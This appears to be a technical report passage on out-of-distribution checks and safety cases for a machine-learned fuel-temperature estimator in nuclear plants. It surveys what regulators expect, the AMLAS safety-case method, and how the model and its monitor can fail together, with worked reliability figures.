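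Under TR 5469, developers instead derive their own acceptance criteria, which may include limits on a model's estimated uncertainty. They then use these in an overall argument that the risk is acceptable under a general principle, such as reducing it as low as reasonably practicable. The safety function's permitted failure rate determines how much testing the model and monitor need.

Suppose a function may fail on no more than one demand in 100. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need 299 test accidents in which the monitor never accepted a dangerously wrong estimate (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Each of Shorthill and colleagues' three test sets had 255 accidents and no accepted errors, so each supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on the failure rate. The half-million time steps in each set do not lower this limit, because the steps within one accident are not independent tests.

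Even 299 accidents would be enough only if they resembled those the plant will face. TR 5469 calls this resemblance a key assumption of any statistical evaluation, and OOD checks are used because it may not hold.

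## What nuclear regulators and nuclear bodies ask for

A nuclear operator needs its regulator to agree to the acceptance criteria for a learned model, whereas general standards let operators set their own. The regulator first considers what would happen if the function failed, and this largely determines how much evidence it expects.

### Grading a function by its importance to safety

IEC 61226, the international standard for grading nuclear I&C functions, has three categories. Category A functions, such as the scram, play the main role in preventing harm from an accident. Category B functions support them, and category C functions have a smaller or indirect role. US practice mostly separates safety-related equipment from everything else.

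The grade determines which software standard applies. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its annex lists IEC 60880 for software in category A functions and IEC 62138 for software in categories B and C. Neither standard was written for learned models.

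An invented example shows how the grade changes the amount of evidence needed. Suppose a network must trigger a scram when a pump fails, which happens once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate a failed scram no more than once in 100,000 years. The scram can then fail on at most one demand in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 30,000 test accidents with no failures. If the same network only helps planners decide which pump to inspect first, a wrong answer may lead to a wasted inspection, and a few hundred tests could be enough.

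### Four regions of use

The three regulators sort AI systems into four regions by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without human involvement. The table gives examples for the reactor in the loss-of-flow problem.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | Informs people | The network picks out old simulations for engineers to study |
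| 2 | Minimal or none | Acts with little or no human intervention | A model adjusts the ventilation in an office building |
| 3 | Could be significant | People can verify the output before using it | Engineers use the network to help choose a scram setting, then check the setting with GOTHIC |
| 4 | Could be significant | People cannot verify the output in time | A high estimate of fuel temperature triggers a scram |

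CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC distinguish region 3 from region 4 by whether anyone can verify the output within a reasonable time. In a fast transient, an operator advised by a system such as NAMAC has seconds to act and cannot verify a fuel temperature that no instrument measures. The advice therefore belongs nearer to region 4, even though a person makes the decision. An OOD check doesn't change this because it doesn't verify the estimate.

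Systems in the low-consequence regions can still affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should.

### What the three regulators say about unfamiliar inputs

The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so an operator cannot comply with it or breach it. It is still useful because it indicates what the regulators are likely to ask about.

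The regulators expect that a deployed model will encounter data that its training data do not represent, and they suggest automated, continuous monitoring to detect and mitigate drift. They distinguish data drift, in which the original data no longer represent the operating data, from model drift, in which the model no longer represents the underlying phenomenon. These are close to the covariate shift and concept shift described earlier, and an input check can detect only data drift. The regulators do not discuss how a plant would detect model drift in a quantity it cannot measure, which is the harder problem for fuel temperature. They also do not name a detection method, metric or threshold.

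Nuclear regulators and nuclear bodies mainly address AI failure through the architecture around the model. They recommend using the simplest suitable technology, limiting the model's inputs and outputs with conventional systems, and adding independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single element. They recommend this because, in their view, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail.

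In the scram example, suppose the plant has a conventional low-flow scram and a second scram based on the network. If each failed on one demand in 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail together on one demand in 10,000, which meets the target. If the regulator gives the network no numerical credit, the conventional scram has to meet the target by itself. The network may still add some protection, but the plant cannot count it in the safety argument.

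The regulators' claim seems too strong if it covers all statistical testing, but it is fair for unfamiliar states, where nobody can establish the input profile these tests depend on.

The regulators say the control room may need new alarms to indicate questionable AI performance, along with displays of the model's uncertainty. An OOD detector could trigger such an alarm. The regulators also want designers to decide who recognises that a person should take over, how the handover works, and when the AI may resume control. Published tests of OOD checks rarely cover the return of control to the AI. A monitor that accepts the network's estimates again as soon as the OOD score recovers could return control to the network during an accident.

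### Moving a model to a new use

A model can also become unsuitable when the plant changes how it uses the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building, which an operator wants to install in a room with safety-related equipment. The new room may differ in ways the developers never considered.

ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommends assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase. It also recommends preparing a hazard analysis for each way of deploying the system.

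The 2023 rule puts the burden of proof on the engineers, whereas an OOD check accepts an input unless it looks unfamiliar. If engineers had trained the two-input network only on steady operation, they would have to justify the data for accident conditions before using the network in those conditions, even if an OOD check would accept the readings.

### A warning against relying on OOD monitors

The most direct comment on OOD checks is in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by Adelard, a consultancy that ONR hired. It concludes that, for now, developers should not rely heavily on monitors to detect OOD errors. They should instead make the models more robust and explore the consequences of such errors in the hazard analysis. The report is research for the regulator and does not bind operators.

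Adelard gives several reasons:

- The monitor depends on the training data, so it is about as hard to assure as the model.
- Detection methods assume that the training data have the same distribution as the data in operation.
- Improving detection can sometimes make the model's predictions less accurate.
- Designers may describe the operational design domain in terms that no automatic check can measure, such as suitable lighting for a camera.

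The first reason is strong for an autoencoder or an ensemble, but weaker for a distance check on three variables, which an engineer can test almost exhaustively. The second is too broad. A calibrated false-alarm rate requires familiar data to keep the same distribution, but a distance check can flag a stopped pump no matter how often each training accident occurs in service. The third doesn't apply to a check that leaves the model unchanged. The last fits images better than plant data, though plants have a similar problem, since "the fuel is in normal condition" is easy to write in a specification but no flow meter can confirm it.

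Adelard's conclusion is sounder than some of the reasons for it. Even the simplest distance check misses wrong training data, changes in the fuel and sudden changes between nearby points. A more robust network would not fix those problems either, so the advice to study the consequences of failure is probably the most useful part for a reactor.

Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. Environment monitors check the inputs and surroundings, health monitors the model's internal state, and behaviour monitors the output. A distance check on the inputs counts as environment monitoring, and measuring the spread of an ensemble counts as health monitoring. LADDR is partly an environment monitor and partly a behaviour monitor, because it compares both the inputs and the estimate with stored samples.

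Adelard says that confidence scores should not be treated as probabilities or used to calculate reliability. The "instantaneous success rate" in DARE is a reliability figure calculated by treating confidence scores as probabilities. ONR would probably object if an applicant presented it as a probability of success.

A stricter option is to accept only inputs that developers have tested and that the model is known to handle correctly. Adelard objects that this would give up much of the benefit of AI, which includes extrapolating from existing data. That objection is weaker for a reactor. A virtual sensor that works only for accidents similar to tested ones is still useful, because it estimates a quantity that no instrument measures, and operators have the most reason to distrust the model when it extrapolates.

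A model trained mostly on data from normal operation may be more accurate in those conditions, but it will be more sensitive to drift. If developers spread the training data over a wider range to make the model more resilient and reduce the number of rejections, they may worsen the estimates that operators use every day.

Adelard also doubts that a conventional system can usually stand in for the model after a rejection, because the plant would probably have installed that system in the first place if it could do the same job. The fallback is therefore likely to be a person. This is too pessimistic for the loss-of-flow accident, because the plant can fall back on the low-flow scram.

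### ONR's trials with weld and waste inspection

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and nuclear companies worked through mock assurance cases for two kinds of application. The report is not a formal regulatory position. Neither application controls a reactor, but both raise the question of whether training data match the data in service.

In the first, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C considered AI for inspecting radiographs of welds. One model would separate films with defects from clear ones, and another would decide which defects need action. A human radiographer would check only a sample of the decisions. The target is a 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, at 95% confidence. To show this, a test would need to include at least 29 such defects, all of them detected (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05).

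The developers trained and tested the models on images of each type of defect and included no normal images in either set. Good manufacturing makes defects rare, so most films in service would show sound welds. Unless the sound metal around each defect provides enough examples, the most common input in service could be the one least like the training data. The detection rate on the test set would also not measure how often the models raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

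The second application concerns nuclear waste. One proposed system films drops of sludge, estimates how runny the sludge is from how the drops deform, and advises the operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary aim is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. The developers had not yet collected the training data, but would probably do so by dropping materials with known properties in a test rig. Taking a majority protects against random errors, but if real sludge behaves differently from the test materials, all three drops could be wrong together.

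Another system uses a camera to pick out particular waste items and currently detects about 80% of them. A separate gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. This check does not use the camera or the model, so it can work on an item the model has never seen.

ONR found no fundamental reason these concepts would be incompatible with existing UK regulation, though acceptance would depend on the detailed design. The mock cases had to support three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it continues to meet them. An OOD check is mainly relevant to the third claim.

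ONR warns that unintended changes, including shifts in the distribution of data, can invalidate earlier assurance. It expects operators to have a proportionate way to assess which changes matter, rather than to revalidate completely after every change. An OOD monitor could help start that assessment. For example, if the network begins to reject 5% of readings each day after a new pump is installed, up from 0.1%, engineers have a reason to investigate before anyone finds a wrong estimate.

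ONR also suggests that operators begin with stricter controls and relax them as they gain experience, provided the system can fail safely. This works for sorting waste, where operators can measure how often the model is wrong over thousands of items, but it works poorly for severe accidents, because years of normal operation add no experience of them. An operator who relaxed the OOD threshold after five years without an accident would be using evidence from normal operation to justify a change that also affects how the system behaves in an accident.

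An operator that buys a model from a vendor remains legally accountable, and ONR expects it to understand how the system can fail. If the operator wants an independent distance check, the contract would need to give it access to the training data.

### The RegLab exercise

RegLab is an international project, run under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), for trying out the regulation of new technologies. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) explain in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that regulators, industry and academics use it to work on hypothetical but representative applications. Taking part does not shorten the normal regulatory process or mean that a regulator endorses the technology.

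The first full cycle concerned AI that monitors live data from many sensors for departures from expected behaviour. According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, about 30 regulators, plant licensees, vendors and technologists from organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the UK and the US met in Toronto in October 2025. The supporting bodies included the three regulators that wrote the joint paper and the French, Japanese and Spanish regulators.

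The participants developed a use case from a problem statement, then examined a mock submission covering safety, security, safeguards (controls against the diversion of nuclear material) and environmental protection. The AI's purposes were to detect faults early, manage changing risk, schedule maintenance and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

The last purpose needs much stronger evidence than the others. Suppose a plant normally keeps its coolant 40 °C below a limit, and the operator relies on the AI to cut that margin to 15 °C. An undetected error of 20 °C in the coolant temperature could then take the coolant over the limit, where before it would have been harmless. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use.

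According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants concluded that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where the safety consequences are high. They wanted justifications that an auditor could check quantitatively, and training data that are representative and well governed as well as plentiful. They also recommended further work on standards for verifying and validating AI, practical boundaries for its use, and ways to manage the remaining risk.

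Neither NEA's summary nor the account in Nuclear News mentions OOD detection by name. The closest suggestion is to set tight boundaries that keep an AI application within the conditions it was trained on. An OOD check is one way to enforce such a boundary.

That suggestion creates a problem for this use if the AI learned only from normal operation. A plant fault takes the readings outside the training data, which is what the AI is supposed to report, so a boundary around all the readings would switch the system off when it was most useful. Engineers could instead put the boundary around the operating mode, defined by quantities such as the power level and the number of pumps running, and let the AI look for unusual readings within that mode. They would then have to show that no fault changes those quantities, or treat any unplanned change in them as an alarm.

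Another idea from the exercise was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. For example, a heat balance still applies at a power level missing from the training data, although its assumptions can fail in a transient. This is an advantage over a distance check, which can only flag the power level as unlike the training data.

The project continues until September 2027. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* describes the next meeting, in Korea in May 2026, with about 40 participants from eight countries.

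### An older use of data-driven models in I&C

Nuclear regulators have some experience with data-driven models. The IAEA counts on-line condition monitoring with neural networks among the classic applications of machine learning in reactors. In one form, a model estimates each sensor's expected reading from those of related sensors. If the difference between the estimate and the actual reading grows and persists, the sensor has probably drifted, and a technician recalibrates it. Sensors that show no drift can go longer between calibrations. The US regulator accepted the general concept in 2000, subject to conditions.

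Calibration monitoring is only a partial precedent for a virtual sensor for fuel temperature. A calibration monitor estimates something that an instrument also measures, so a technician can settle any disagreement by testing the instrument. Nobody can check an estimate of fuel temperature this way. Calibration monitoring also allows time to investigate, because instrument drift usually develops over months.

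The two uses differ just as much in what happens when the plant enters an unfamiliar state. Suppose the model learned only from full-power operation and the reactor runs at half power for a week. The differences between estimated and actual readings may grow because the model is extrapolating, even though every sensor is working correctly. The plant can suspend the monitoring for that week and lose very little. But if the model's fuel temperature estimate is rejected during an accident, the operator has no estimate when a decision is needed.

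Undetected drift in a sensor could still be serious if the sensor feeds the protection system. Calibration monitoring would therefore often fall in the joint paper's region 3, where a failure could affect safety but people have time to verify the output.

### Where the bodies differ

The IAEA's 2025 report (NR-T-1.26) addresses data quality, monitoring after deployment and graded approaches to risk. It sets no requirements, and its guidance does not represent a consensus of member states. The IAEA's separate safety standards take precedence on safety. The IEC's TR 63468 (2023), on AI in nuclear I&C, also sets no requirements because it is a technical report. As of April 2026, the IAEA was preparing another publication on the safety and security implications of AI.

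National regulators also work in different ways. UK law mostly sets goals, and the operator has to show that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable. ONR argues that this accommodates AI better than a rules-based regime, where legislation and standards take time to update, though ONR has an obvious interest in that conclusion. An operator could propose an OOD check under UK law without waiting for a standard, but it would have to work out for itself what evidence, and what level of performance, would be enough.

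Acceptance in one country also does not guarantee acceptance in another. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that each may want to assess a similar use itself, although they intend to harmonise their approaches where practicable. A vendor selling one reactor design in all three countries might therefore have to justify the same threshold to each regulator.

The three regulators encourage automated monitoring for drift, while Adelard warns against relying on OOD monitors. These positions are compatible if the regulators mean monitors that detect a gradual shift over thousands of readings and Adelard means monitors that decide whether one reading in an accident is safe to use. Detecting a gradual shift is easier, and if the monitor misses it, there is more time for other evidence to reveal it.

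Neither the three-regulator paper nor ONR's 2026 sandbox report describes a regulator accepting an OOD check as part of a real safety submission. The sandbox and RegLab cases were mock ones, and ONR notes that there are still few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

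## Using the check as evidence in a safety case

An operator who wants a regulator to accept an OOD check has to show how the check helps keep the plant safe. Operators usually do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes nuclear energy among the industries whose standards and regulations require safety cases.

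### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a top claim about the system. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test result. They also record why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the top claim, the conditions under which the claims hold, and their assumptions. Engineers in many industries draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which makes it easy to spot a branch that ends without evidence.

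Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, the best-known method for building safety cases for machine learning, and describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage includes a template argument that developers fill in with the details of their own system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes a car for pedestrians. The process requires 34 items of evidence, so even a very good OOD detector would be a small part of the case.

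AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the hazards of the whole system and given the component the right safety requirements. For the fuel-temperature network, a requirement might be that during any slowdown of pump 1, either the estimate stays within 10 °C of the true temperature or the monitor rejects it within two seconds. The two-second limit comes from the invented transient used earlier, in which the fuel heats by 5 °C a second.

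### A case for the fuel-temperature sensor

Suppose operators use the estimate to decide whether to keep running at full power after a pump slows, and the fuel has to stay below 700 °C. The top claim is that no undetected error of more than 10 °C leads to an unsafe action. Smaller errors also have to be harmless, so the operators' instructions must tell them to reduce power at 690 °C or below. Four claims support the top one:

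- **Data:** the training data are correct and include the accidents in the hazard analysis.
- **Accuracy:** where the data cover the plant's state, the estimate is within 10 °C of the true temperature.
- **Monitor:** where they do not, the monitor rejects the estimate in time.
- **Fallback:** the plant stays safe after a rejection.

The argument is that the estimate is good enough when the plant's state is covered, and that the monitor hands over to a safe fallback when it is not.

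This works only if "covered" means the same thing in the accuracy claim and the monitor claim. Suppose engineers have tested the network's accuracy down to 60% flow, but the monitor accepts readings down to 50% because some training samples lie there. Between 50% and 60%, the monitor will accept readings for which nobody has shown that the network's estimate is accurate. The simplest remedy is to define the covered region as whatever the monitor accepts and test the network's accuracy throughout that region.

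The table shows where each kind of evidence from an OOD check belongs.

| Evidence from the check | Claim it supports | What else that claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| A map of gaps in the training data | Data | A hazard analysis, and measurements that confirm the simulator |
| The network's errors on test accidents that the monitor accepts | Accuracy | A limit on the simulator's own error, and a search for sudden changes such as boiling |
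| The share of wrong estimates rejected in kinds of accident withheld from training | Monitor | Tests of response time, sensor faults and software |
| The number of rejections in normal operation | Fallback, by showing how often the plant will need it | Tests of the fallback itself in fast transients |
| The acceptance of one reading at run time | None by itself | All the evidence for the data and accuracy claims |

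The last row is the easiest to misread. An accepted reading means that the plant is in the region where engineers have argued that the network is accurate. If they never made that argument, or made it badly, acceptance is very little evidence that the network's output is accurate. Most of the premises that connect closeness with a small error belong under the data and accuracy claims, and engineers have to establish them before switching on the monitor.

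The model's own confidence cannot replace the monitor claim. Besides the random forest described earlier, Walker and colleagues tested support vector regression on the pump-motor data. One version predicted nearly the same temperature for all the points farthest from the training data, with narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained none of the true values. Another version's intervals contained all the true values, but only because they were too wide to be useful.

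AMLAS has counterparts to the monitor and fallback claims. In the 2021 version, developers have to show that the system will identify dangerous erroneous behaviour and respond to it acceptably. They also have to monitor the key assumptions behind the model. Comparing inputs with the training data appears only in an explanatory note, so developers can follow AMLAS without an OOD check.

The 2021 wording concerns erroneous behaviour that developers have already identified, so it fits OOD inputs poorly. In the 2025 version, developers record their assumptions about deployment, including the inputs they expect, and plan how to manage violations. This seems better because a monitor can detect that an assumption has failed even if nobody predicted how it would. Paterson and colleagues still list developing such monitoring among their open questions.

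### Uses before and after the plant starts up

Hodge and colleagues argue that OOD detection is useful at every stage of development, and some of the most valuable uses come before the model enters service.

Engineers should specify a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because developers cannot test a requirement that only calls for "a robust OOD detector".

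When preparing the training data, engineers can run the check on every accident in the hazard analysis to find gaps. Where data are hard to collect, developers can use generative models to produce artificial examples. Hodge and colleagues warn that these models may reproduce biases in the data they are trained on. A generator trained only on liquid sodium, for instance, has no data from which to reproduce the effects of boiling.

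If a gap is too hard to fill, engineers can narrow the safety claim. For the fuel-temperature network, they could exclude slowdowns more severe than those in the training data.

The same scores help testers choose difficult cases. Paterson and colleagues recommend an adversarial attitude and say that verification data will tend to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. For a reactor, testers would pick accidents near the edge of the covered region. Engineers need a separate, representative set to estimate the error rate in service, because a set chosen for difficulty can't provide that estimate.

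In operation, the detector can flag single unusual readings, gradual shifts and entirely new situations. Hodge and colleagues say it can also trigger retraining of the model and the detector, and a revision of the safety case. Retraining a virtual sensor needs some care because the rejected readings come without true fuel temperatures. Engineers can use these readings to choose which plant states to simulate, and the simulator supplies the temperatures.

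Suppose a reactor begins to run at half power every night and the monitor rejects every estimate until morning. Engineers simulate half-power operation and compare the results with the network's estimates. If the estimates are off by 18 °C, the network needs retraining. If they are never off by more than 4 °C, the engineers could leave the network alone and add the tested states to the monitor's stored samples. A match with the stored samples would then show that engineers have tested the network in similar conditions, which is better evidence than similarity to its training data.

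Some reasons to revise a safety case can't be detected from the inputs. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in hospitals revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. An OOD detector would not be expected to flag those samples, so people also need to review how the system is used.

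### The York survey's warnings

Hodge and colleagues warn safety engineers against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. Some of the papers they reviewed equate "in-distribution" with "safe" and "OOD" with "unsafe". A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. In the reactor, that 1% might consist entirely of accidents in which pump 1 stops.

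A system can operate safely on out-of-distribution inputs, but its safety case cannot support a claim about those inputs because it is based on an assumed operating domain.

A harder problem is the semantic gap, the difference between what engineers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Suppose the engineers want warning of any overheating caused by a loss of flow, but their specification covers only pump failures. Debris blocks the channel around a few fuel rods. The total flow and the plenum temperature barely change, so the monitor accepts the estimate while those rods overheat. This example also involves a feature gap, because two very different plant states look almost the same in the quantities the detector uses. A thermometer at the outlet of each fuel channel might help, but lowering the threshold would not.

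They add that most OOD research stops at the effect on the learned component and does not follow an error through to the rest of the system. The effect on the rest of the system matters when choosing a tolerance. An estimate 15 °C too high might make operators reduce power needlessly, while one 15 °C too low might make them act too late. Chen and colleagues weight the two errors equally in their definition of peril. A safety case should give separate figures for overestimates and underestimates, because only underestimates threaten the fuel directly.

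### How reliable the monitor has to be

Once the safety case depends on the monitor, the monitor is a safety component too. How reliable it has to be depends on what else protects the plant.

Suppose the plant can tolerate an unsafe outcome in one pump accident in 10,000, and the network is wrong in 20% of pump accidents. If a conventional scram fails in one accident in 1,000 and shares no faults with the network or its monitor, the network and monitor can together fail in up to one accident in ten. The monitor can then miss half of the network's errors. Without the scram, it can miss only one error in 2,000. Hawkins and colleagues make the general point that redundant components without machine learning can reduce what is required of the learned component.

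It is hard to show that a monitor has a low miss rate, and it gets harder as the network improves. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1% of the network's errors, engineers again need 299 accidents without a miss, but the network must be wrong in all of them. If the network is wrong in only 1% of accidents, engineers have to simulate about 30,000 accidents to find 299 errors.

The type of monitor also matters. Ferreira and colleagues call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them highly reliable. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but would use them for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements. Their judgement is general and rests partly on earlier work. It would not rule out an ensemble for an advisory display, but it is a reason to prefer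 a simple distance check for anything more critical.

Even a distance check can fail in ordinary ways. The computer may stop, so the display should show the estimate only while the monitor keeps sending new acceptances. The stored training samples are part of the safety component, and a corrupted file could make the monitor accept states it should reject. The check must also finish in time. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. Comparing every reading with every stored sample is slow, but it takes about the same time for each reading, which makes the worst case easier to establish.

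### Testing against states that nobody has listed

Engineers cannot list every unfamiliar state, but they can withhold a known kind of state from training and test whether the monitor flags it. Walker and colleagues did this with three and a half years of data from a nuclear plant's pump. They trained on data in which the water temperature changed by no more than 15 °F between intake and outlet, and tested on the rest. An isolation forest, which identifies points that a few random splits can separate from the others, flagged 94% of the 972 withheld points. It missed only points fairly close to the training data.

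This is encouraging, but all the test points were unusual in the same variable. A stronger test would repeat the exercise, withholding a different kind of state each time, such as half-power operation or a weak response from pump 2. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat the safety analysis identifies, because it may detect some kinds of threat much better than others.

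For a distance check, engineers can also prove that some states nobody has imagined will get low scores. Suppose the check uses LADDR's curve with a width of 20 kg/s for flow and scores each reading by its nearest sample. Any reading more than 4.3 kg/s from every stored flow then scores below 0.5, whatever caused it and whatever the other variables are, so the proof doesn't require a list of accidents. It doesn't cover causes that leave the readings unchanged, such as ageing fuel or the blocked channel, so the safety case has to deal with those separately.

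Before anyone relies on the monitor, engineers can also run it in the plant without showing its output to the operators, which AMLAS calls a shadow deployment. This gives realistic counts of false alarms, but the data will probably include no accidents.

### What changes when the data change

Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update. Suppose engineers add 250 simulated severe accidents to the training data. After retraining, the monitor begins to accept states that it used to reject. If the new simulations contain an error, the network learns to predict a wrong temperature, and the monitor no longer protects operators by rejecting it.

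The network and the stored samples also have to change together. If a plant installs the new samples but keeps the old network, the monitor will accept severe accidents that the old network was not trained on. A simple safeguard is to keep the software from starting unless the two have matching version numbers.

The update also uses up test data, because the 250 accidents can no longer serve as a test of unfamiliar states. Engineers need a new withheld set and have to check the threshold again. A detector that keeps learning in service would continually need new test data and threshold checks, and Hodge and colleagues warn that such learning also changes the detector's specification.

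A model can change even when its data stay the same. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, developers move a traffic-sign detector to a smaller computer that stores its weights less precisely. They have to repeat the verification tests because the model may perform worse. An OOD check on the inputs would give the same scores before and after the move, so it would not detect a drop in performance.

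### When the model and the monitor fail together

Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate is valid only if the failures are independent, so that the monitor is no more likely to miss an input when the network is wrong about it. For a network that is wrong on 1% of readings and a monitor that misses 10% of unfamiliar inputs, the multiplication predicts that operators will see a wrong estimate on 0.1% of readings.

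Results from Wang and colleagues' dropout check show how far off this can be. It missed 2% of wrong predictions overall, and the network was wrong on 3% of readings from familiar accidents. Multiplying gives 0.06%. In fact the check missed every error on the familiar accidents, so the true figure was 3%, about 50 times higher. (Those errors were all below 5 °C, so they would be harmless with a 10 °C tolerance.)

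A simple formula allows for shared causes. Let e be the network's error rate, m the monitor's miss rate for errors with separate causes, and c the share of errors whose cause also defeats the monitor:

rate of accepted errors = e × [c + (1 − c) × m]

With e = 1% and m = 10%, the rate of undetected errors is 0.1% if c is zero, 0.19% if one error in ten has a shared cause, and 0.55% if half of them do. A better detector hardly helps when c is large. If half the errors have a shared cause, the rate would still be 0.5% even with a monitor that caught all the others.

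The most common shared cause is probably the training data, because an error in GOTHIC affects both the network's estimate and the stored temperatures that LADDR compares it with. Such an error may not appear in the error rate e, because engineers measure e against GOTHIC. Suppose e is 1% in tests, and GOTHIC is wrong by more than the tolerance on another 0.5% of readings. The true rate of accepted errors is then about 0.6%, but the rate estimated from the tests is still 0.1%.

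Wrong labels can also make the detector less reliable. Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods for images, in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced overall performance. Many of the methods could not distinguish OOD images from familiar images that the classifier got wrong. A distance check on inputs alone avoids this problem because it does not use labels.

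Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are detectors built into the model, from wrappers, which are separate detectors placed around it, and describe wrappers' predictions as independent. A wrapper has its own algorithm, but it usually shares the model's training data, and often the model's sensors and the code that processes their readings.

Repeating a measurement doesn't make its errors independent. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector must be 80% accurate, and the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If the errors were independent, the majority of five images would be right 94% of the time. But if dark clothing hides a pedestrian in one image, it probably hides them in the next four.

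### Making the failures less alike

There are three main repairs, and each has a weakness of its own.

AMLAS requires verification data that are independent of the model's development. New runs of the GOTHIC simulator would keep developers from tuning the network to the test, but they would contain the same physics errors as the training data. A second simulator, written by other people, is better if it does not rely on the same measured properties of the fuel. Measurements are better still. A test reactor can irradiate a few fuel rods with thermocouples inside them, and even a few results could reveal that a simulator's temperatures are always 15 °C too low. Separate data cannot replace the training inputs in a distance check, which compares new inputs with those on which the network was trained or tested.

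**Physics limits.** In a solid cylindrical rod that produces heat evenly, the steady temperature rise from surface to centre is:

ΔT = q / (4πk)

Here q is the heat produced per metre of rod and k is the fuel's thermal conductivity. With q at 30,000 W/m and k at 20 W/m·K, the temperature rise is 119 °C. If irradiation lowers k to 16 W/m·K, the rise is 149 °C. A monitor could use this formula to reject an estimate that is too low for the present power, even if the inputs are familiar. If engineers take k from the simulator, however, the limit will contain the simulator's error. They should instead use the lowest value that measurements on irradiated fuel support, although the limit will then sometimes reject good estimates of fresh fuel. The formula applies only to steady conditions, so a fast transient needs a version that includes the time the fuel takes to heat up.

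A plant could run a diverse second model and reject the network's estimate when the two models differ by more than a few degrees. A random forest trained on the same GOTHIC data would help catch errors from how the network learned, such as the bad band near 84.5% flow, but not errors in GOTHIC itself. To catch those, the second model would need data from another source, and ideally other sensors as well.

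Suppose the network has a 1% error rate, half of those errors are shared with the monitor, and a physics limit catches 80% of the shared errors. The rate of accepted errors falls from 0.55% to 0.15%, even if the limit catches none of the other errors. Without the limit, improving the OOD detector until it missed only the shared errors would still leave the rate at 0.5%. The 80% is an assumption, and engineers would have to measure it against something other than the simulator.
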